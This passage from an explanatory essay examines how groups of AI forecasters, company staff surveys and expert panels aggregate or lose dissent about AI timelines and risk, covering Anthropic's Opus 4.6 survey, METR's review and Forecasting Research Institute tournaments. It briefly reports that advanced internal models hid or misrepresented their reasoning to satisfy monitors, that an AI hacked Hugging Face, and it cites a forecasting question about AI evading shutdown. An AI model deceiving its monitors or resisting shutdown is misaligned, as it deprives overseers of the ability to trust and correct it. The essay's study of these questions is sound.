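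The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed a view of their own because it sounded better. Others may have named someone who was deferring to Cotra. The effective size of such a group is probably much smaller than 91, but the survey is too rough to show by how much.

People can also dismiss outsiders by reflex. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that current AI methods have basic limits. A safety researcher might ignore such an argument because of who made it, or become more confident that advanced AI is near. Becoming more confident would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to make the argument when advanced AI was near than when it was far off. Cremer thought effective altruists trusted one another more than they trusted academic experts, which sometimes let them dismiss criticism without examining it.

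Reflexively dismissing a critic can make a group's errors more correlated, because everyone throws out the same evidence. Researchers can avoid this without deferring to the critic by reading Marcus's argument and, if they reject it, giving reasons that others can check.

### Six forecasters who moved together

On 10 November 2026, six authors at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published AI forecasts with much earlier dates than their previous ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All six now expected it to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of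 arriving before 2029.

The change was sudden. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

The authors say the biggest single influence was a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a multiplier that high by November.

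The main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median arrival date of February 2027. A simplified version, which extrapolated recent progress in a straight line, gave July or September 2027. A separate extrapolation, from people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. The first two results support each other less than they appear to, because the second method is a simplified version of the first.

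The six could have moved together because they read the same evidence, because they influenced one another, or because the project had attracted people who would react alike. Different records would help to test each explanation:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Each author moves after reading METR's report alone, and so do readers with no ties to the group | Private forecasts from before the report, after reading it and after discussion, with the same from unconnected readers |
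| Mutual influence | Authors move by different amounts after reading, then converge when they talk | The same private forecasts, plus drafts and messages showing who argued what, and when |
| Selection | Authors already reason alike, and equally informed people who left or declined to join react differently | Earlier forecasts and models from current staff, former staff and people who declined |

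Suppose two authors privately expected the milestone in 2029 and 2032. If they moved to 2027 and 2028 after reading the report separately, most of the change came from the report. If reading it moved them only to 2028 and 2031, and they both said 2027 after a meeting, the discussion mattered too. The messages might then show whether one author gave the other a new argument or only a number.

AI Futures Project keeps better public records than most groups. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate forecasts for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. But the forecasts were published months apart, so they cannot show what each forecaster thought after reading METR's report but before discussing it with the others.

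Selection probably had some effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI to write a sequel to an earlier scenario, which had predicted the following years of AI progress reasonably well. People who found rapid progress implausible were unlikely to join. But selection alone cannot explain the timing, since three of the same people had hardly changed their forecasts in August.

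Other people, including Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also moved toward earlier dates after METR's report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*), as the shared-evidence explanation predicts. However, Christiano founded the organisation where METR began, and he and Kokotajlo were among the people forum users most often deferred to in 2022. Forecasts from readers outside this circle would be a better test.

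Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. If he is right, the six may have been waiting for a source they trusted, which would explain why they changed their views at the same time. Waiting may have been reasonable, because AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress and METR offered an outside check.

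Since METR's estimate influenced all six authors, their agreement adds much less evidence than six separate investigations would. They may all be right if METR has measured the acceleration correctly, but if METR has overestimated it, their forecasts are all likely to be too early.

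## Dissent and staff surveys inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies see new models before the public does, so outsiders who estimate the risks of AI depend partly on what those employees report. Outsiders can miss an employee's doubt because the employee never voices it, or because the company leaves it out when it summarises what its staff think. A staff survey run in early 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how a company can lose doubts that employees have written down.

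### Sixteen employees and one threshold

Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels of ability, such as being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached this level, because it did too well on most of them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

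The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if its tools and surrounding software improved. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less may not know it well enough to judge it.

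Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five directly, but not the other 11. According to the system card, each of the five either had been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card's summary of the results states that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

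Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise states that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It refers readers to the system card for details but does not mention that five people had first answered differently. It rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as very low.

In the summary of its original review of this part of the report, METR (2026) points out that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as saying that the model fell short of the threshold, although that person had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it is Anthropic's inference. Anthropic's own reviewers had also examined the report, yet the mistake was still there when METR read it.

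Taking silence for agreement is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, but careless summarising would explain this mistake just as well.

### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each criticism by severity. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty without overturning the report's main conclusion, while a "minor" one is very unlikely to change that conclusion. METR found no "critical" issues, meaning ones serious enough to affect the conclusion.

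METR rated the survey's answer scale a significant issue. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Ruth, at 40 percent, and Karl, at 5, would have ticked the same box. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of a replacement at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Even if everyone had chosen the lowest answer from the start, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

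METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, and rated this issue significant too. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgments about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed how much improved tools could raise its performance. The employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Real differences between jobs may explain some of that range, but it is too wide to inspire much confidence in a forecast by the same people.

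METR considered the survey's framing a minor issue. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards), and employees read at the start that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether that level applied. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees learned what the company expected before they gave their own view. METR thought this might lead them to understate the model's abilities, and recommended neutral wording.

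The sample size of 16 was another minor issue. If one employee in six believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time. Even if all 16 sincerely answered "no", a sizeable minority of the company could have disagreed.

METR rated the selective follow-up as minor too. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but nothing Anthropic told it about these conversations suggested that they had put strong pressure on anyone. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, so it could not judge their tone.

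The survey also left out an important possibility, that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers. For example, AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people decided what to study. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests that this had begun by November 2026, although AI had not yet replaced the company's researchers.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any of the relevant fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion, but its survey did little to support it.

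METR was not entirely independent, since Anthropic could veto publication of the review and the two exchanged drafts for several weeks. A favourable review under those terms would be weak evidence, but a critical one is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it and, according to METR, removed nothing.

### Pressure or correction

Either the five employees had misread the question and Anthropic helped them correct their answers, or the company's messages made them reluctant to stand by their original answers. Each explanation could also be true of different employees.

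There is good evidence that some of the five were confused. The system card reports that several of them had given other answers that fitted badly with their verdict that the model could replace a researcher. They had said, for example, that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it made them barely more productive. The question was also easy to misread, because it combined a definition of replacement, a three-month deadline, an assumption about better tools and a probability.

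Anthropic also had less to gain from a unanimous answer than it might appear. It had already promised to prepare the extra risk report that crossing the threshold would require, and it called its own case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published the five original answers in the system card, which suggests it was not determined to hide them.

However, the system card says "several" of the five employees changed their answers, not all of them, and it gives two different explanations for the changes. An employee who had been judging an easier threshold had misunderstood the question, but one who became more pessimistic on reflection may have understood it the first time. Reconsidering can improve a judgment, but it can also be a polite way to give in, and Anthropic doesn't report how many employees each explanation covers.

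Laboratory evidence is of limited help here. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less when they had first written down their answers, as these employees had, but the students never had to explain themselves to an employer.

The follow-up could have distorted the count even if every conversation was relaxed and honest, because checking only the answers that suggest high risk can only make the risk look lower. Suppose three of the 16 employees believe that the model meets the threshold. One of them misreads the question and answers "no", while two colleagues who don't believe it misread the question and answer "yes". Anthropic contacts the four people who answered "yes" and corrects the two mistaken answers, which leaves two. It never contacts the person who answered "no" by mistake, so it reports two believers when there are three.

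Asking all 16 people the same clarifying questions would have fixed this. Anthropic could then have checked whether anyone had felt pressured by asking everyone to answer again anonymously. People who had misread the question would have kept their corrected answers, while people who had given in to pressure might have gone back to their original ones.

On the published evidence, misreading probably explains more of the changes than pressure does. But the case is still a problem for the view that aggregation preserves dissent. The employees answered separately, as Solomon would want, and their first answers recorded substantial disagreement. The company then lost that disagreement by revisiting only one side's answers and summarizing the result as "none".

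### Later surveys

Anthropic ran a similar survey on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026. By then METR had already sent the company a draft list of its disagreements. Anthropic did not follow up with any of the participants this time, and it reported their answers as they stood:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
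| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or gave it a 50 percent chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Follow-up | Only with those five | None |
| Result in the company's main summary | Nobody thought the model met the threshold | The original answers |

Reporting the original answers was a clear improvement, although the sample was hardly larger. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping the follow-up, but said it suspected that a clarifying dialogue would have lowered the numbers, as it had the last time. An interviewer who expects the numbers to fall may find it hard to ask neutral questions, which is another reason to have an outsider conduct any follow-up.

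Almost the same share of people gave one of the two higher answers in both surveys, at 31 and 28 percent. This is surprising, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a bigger advance than it had expected from its previous models. Perhaps some people misread the question in February and fewer did in April. Employees might also have become more cautious after hearing that a high answer would bring a message from a colleague. With so few people in each survey, the similarity could easily be due to chance.

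The survey also became less important. Anthropic now based its decision that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy. The officer relied on conversations with employees and on watching how they worked. The company admitted that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. To help, it published examples of the model's mistakes, including one in which the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of a technical rule that a single test could have checked.

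One person who talks to many employees can notice things a survey would miss, such as why a model that passes every test is still frustrating to work with. But that person's judgment depends on how frankly employees speak, and it leaves no set of separate answers that an organization like METR could count again.

By summer, Anthropic's employees seem to have moved further toward a view five of their colleagues had given up in February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, notes that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. The weight this deserves depends on how Anthropic asked them and whether it again challenged any of their answers.

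The August report also used a new test, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company's best internal model scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic estimated that a full substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent. With a test like this, nobody can adjust their answer to suit colleagues, although the 85 percent estimate is still a human judgment.

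When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk from automated AI research as low and reported that outside testing by METR was consistent with that rating.

### Silence in meetings and silence toward outsiders

In the autumn of 2026, employees of several AI companies quarrelled with their employers in public. News reports tended to treat these disputes as evidence that the companies suppress dissent, but dissent can fail to influence a decision for different reasons:

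- Employees may keep quiet in meetings, so that their colleagues never learn of their doubts.
- They may speak freely at work but keep quiet toward outsiders, because of a contract or for fear of losing their jobs.
- They may speak up, and managers may listen to them and then decide against them.

Of the three situations, only silence in meetings can be groupthink in Janis's sense, because in the other two the group has heard the objection, even if it does not act on it. Silence counts only if people hold back to keep the group united, not because they fear dismissal.

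Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, provides the clearest example of silence toward outsiders. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) retells a *Washington Post* report that many of the laboratory's London staff had signed a non-disparagement agreement as a condition of employment. Such an agreement is broader than a promise to keep secrets, because it can stop people from criticising the company at all. One employee thought that the public deserved to know about possible harms from AI and that it often had no other way to find out about them.

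Inside the company, the same employees discussed the clause openly. Dozens of people joined a discussion group that colleagues organised, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody knew whether Google would enforce it, or whether it legally could. One employee said the clause was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

A clause like this distorts what people outside the company hear, though it need not make Google's internal decisions worse, since managers can still hear the criticism. If half of a laboratory's staff are worried about a model and only the other half feel free to talk publicly, outsiders may conclude that the staff agree. Averaging many employees' public statements would not remove this bias.

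### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied the following week in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking a story about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR during an investigation of an incident in which AI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three describe the investigation as unprecedented, say OpenAI worked out its rules on outside contacts as it went along, and maintain that Korbak tried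 to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and had checked with managers before sharing material. The IT department had failed to remove Wang's access to an executive's inbox. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email there and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's statement came out before the letter, so it does not address these details. The two accounts could both be true, because someone can break a rule in good faith, especially while the company is still writing it. A general statement and a letter by the people dismissed are not enough for outsiders to tell whether the punishment was fair.

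The letter is more informative about discussion inside OpenAI. According to the letter, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week before it was written. The writers had just lost their jobs, so they had little reason to flatter the company, though they wanted to show that its culture was worth defending. If their account is right, OpenAI's safety staff were not suffering from groupthink before the dismissals.

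The three fear that their former colleagues will become more cautious. If employees can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, those who can't tell what is allowed will avoid anything that might not be. An employee might stop calling METR, and then stop raising the concerns that used to prompt those calls. A penalty for talking to outsiders could thus also make people less willing to speak up in meetings. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

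This is a prediction, and the letter cannot show whether it came true. Comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals would give better evidence, particularly if OpenAI also asked staff in an anonymous survey whether they had held any back.

### Petitions, policy changes and overruled objections

Many employees of AI companies speak out. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the speed of AI development. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed it.

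Signing a petition becomes safer as more people sign it. A single ally was enough to help Asch's students dissent, and the last of the 394 signatories had 393 allies. Because earlier signatures encourage later ones, the 394 signatures are not independent judgments. Some people will have signed because colleagues they respect had already done so. It is also impossible to tell from the total why others did not sign. They may have disagreed with the petition, been afraid to put their names to it, or not read it.

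Some dissent has changed what companies do. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also claim some of the credit for OpenAI's move from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the progress of the company's own technology ultimately drove its positions.

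The most influential researchers are also very hard to replace, and companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can annoy an executive without much risk to their careers. A junior employee, or one whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, may see the same dangers and say nothing. The frankness of famous researchers is therefore weak evidence that everyone else feels safe speaking up.

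The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's decision to raise a risk level in the August report was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They evidently argued before the company chose the higher rating over the more reassuring one.

### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published the broadest claim about dissent inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. The sources also said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had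 sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This disagreement suggests that people were not suppressing their doubts for the sake of harmony.

It is harder to tell whether executives were listening. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profits first. An executive might be out of touch because nobody delivers bad news. But employees might also say this of an executive who had heard every argument and decided, against their view, that the risk was worth taking.

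The leaders' public statements suggest they knew about the risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment research had publicly quoted a warning by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. When Mills asked for comment, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a model to improve security. The dispute therefore seems to be mostly about how much to slow down rather than whether the danger exists.

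Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small sample for a survey. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and colleagues who attended the same meetings may all have described the same few incidents. The article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists in both companies, but it cannot show whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of them.

The right remedy depends on why dissent has no effect. If employees stay quiet in meetings, collecting their answers privately before discussion and using anonymous rounds should help. If a contract keeps them from speaking publicly, the company can change the contract or give outside reviewers more access. These remedies would do little for employees whom managers have heard and overruled. Those employees would need someone outside management, such as a regulator or an independent board, with the power to reach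 a different decision.

These public disputes don't show how much employees leave unsaid, because we hear only from the people who speak up. To estimate this, a company could ask a random half of its staff to say under their own names whether the newest model is safe to release, and ask the other half anonymously. If 10 percent of the named group and 30 percent of the anonymous group answered that it was unsafe, then about a fifth of the staff would have a doubt they were unwilling to express under their own names.

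## Panels and tournaments that estimate AI risk

Many employees of AI companies fear an AI catastrophe. They can describe the models they work on, but nobody has seen such a catastrophe. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked experts and superforecasters how likely one is. Panel members give separate estimates and do not have to agree.

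### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe, while acknowledging that they may be wrong.

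The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone.
2. They discussed the questions in online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The members argued again, then submitted new individual forecasts.
4. Teams exchanged arguments with other teams, and everyone gave a final forecast.

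The Institute rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, with prizes for well-written reasons, because it wanted participants to improve one another's forecasts. It needed another way to reward forecasts about 2050 and 2100. Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the Institute that participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say on these questions, and that the best predictors got the highest scores. The Institute calls this reciprocal scoring.

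A catastrophe, in the tournament's questions, meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for the chance that AI would cause each:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
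| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Much of the argument was about how AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to spend the resources needed to hunt them down. Others replied that there were many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

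The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. A donor deciding where to give more money could have used that answer even though the groups disagreed about the probability.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and roughly half of the experts dropped out. People who found the subject far-fetched were probably less likely to sign up for months of work on it, or to stay.

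### Four months of argument

The debate changed very few minds. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) report "minimal convergence" among the participants, who still disagreed about AI at the end.

The gap between the groups did not narrow, even though the participants had months to talk, a financial reason to persuade one another and a written record of the other side's arguments. This is strong evidence that neither discussion nor hearing that others disagree is enough by itself to make people agree.

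The tournament is a weaker test of Solomon's complaint about expert panels because participants, unlike the Cold War radiation scientists, did not have to sign a joint answer, and none risked a promotion by holding out. If the Institute had ordered them to publish a single probability, they might well have produced one.

The superforecasters and experts also had less contact than "four months" suggests. Some participants said afterwards that they were tired by the time the two groups met, that nobody had to post in the merged teams, and that comment threads were a poor place to sort out such a complicated disagreement.

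The individual answers give little sign that people conformed to their own group while resisting the other, even after team discussions. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Continued disagreement is not a success either, because people who regard the other side as equally competent should move at least part of the way toward its estimate on learning that it is very different from their own. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the disagreement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more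 freely when no embarrassing result could arrive for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

That evidence concerns the participants who were worried about AI. A superforecaster who dismissed every argument about AI without thinking about it would have changed their forecast just as little, and we can't tell from the final forecasts alone who was being stubborn and who had good reasons.

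### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Some readers suspected that the two sides had never really understood each other. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

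The participants read background material, argued on a forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
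|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Persuasion accounted for little of the small narrowing between the two groups. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

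Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

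The gap shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as AI halving the population. The concerned group then gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent, so much of the dispute was about timing. Disagreement over whether a few people in remote places would survive cannot fully explain the gap before 2100, because the groups also differed on the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before then. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

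Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to general views about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Neither starting point is a fact that one side could have kept from the other, so the disagreement was not a hidden profile that better information sharing would resolve.

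The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Events this decade will therefore probably not settle the argument, by the participants' own estimates.

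Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to have noticed new evidence, not because they want to fit in. But if everyone on a panel relies on their peers this way, one or two members could start a cascade by changing their minds.

The project had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed about AI risk. Most people's views are less extreme and may be easier to change. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants.

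### The forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates forecasts from a tournament that included many short-range questions. By mid-2025, the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

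Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Institute compared the probabilities they had given with what happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on three tests for language models. The tests were MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text.

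| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did clearly worse on these four questions, but the results are not independent. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people had expected, and anyone who missed that would have been wrong on all four.

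The participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to get cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, who are generalists, in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on both climate questions.

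Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The Institute had hoped that the short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the catastrophes were. The results therefore give little support to either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent or the experts' estimate of 3 percent.

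### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded opinions in 2022. To track how opinions change, the Institute started a panel in June 2025 that it surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

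The panel is much closer to pure aggregation than the tournament was, because members fill in their surveys separately. They can still compare their forecasts with other people's once the Institute reports a wave, and compare their accuracy as events settle the questions. Members therefore first answer a question before seeing the panel's view, but they may have seen it by the time they answer the same question a year later.

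People with ties to effective altruism were more willing to join, making up 28 percent of respondents but only 14 percent of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories were less willing, making up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the invited group and found that their main results hardly changed. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how interesting people find forecasts about AI.

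Wave 8, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040. Members answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months. In 2022, four months of argument narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters much less, though that argument was about risk rather than impact. Members may have learned from events or from seeing the panel's earlier results, and the averages do not show which.

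The median expert in wave 8 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

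The median expert and superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours at that level of reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to that forecast.

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk, using the tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for a slow case, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid case, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

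| Progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thought smaller disasters were likely, giving a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The low probabilities of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 evidently did not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

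### Predicting the panel instead of the world

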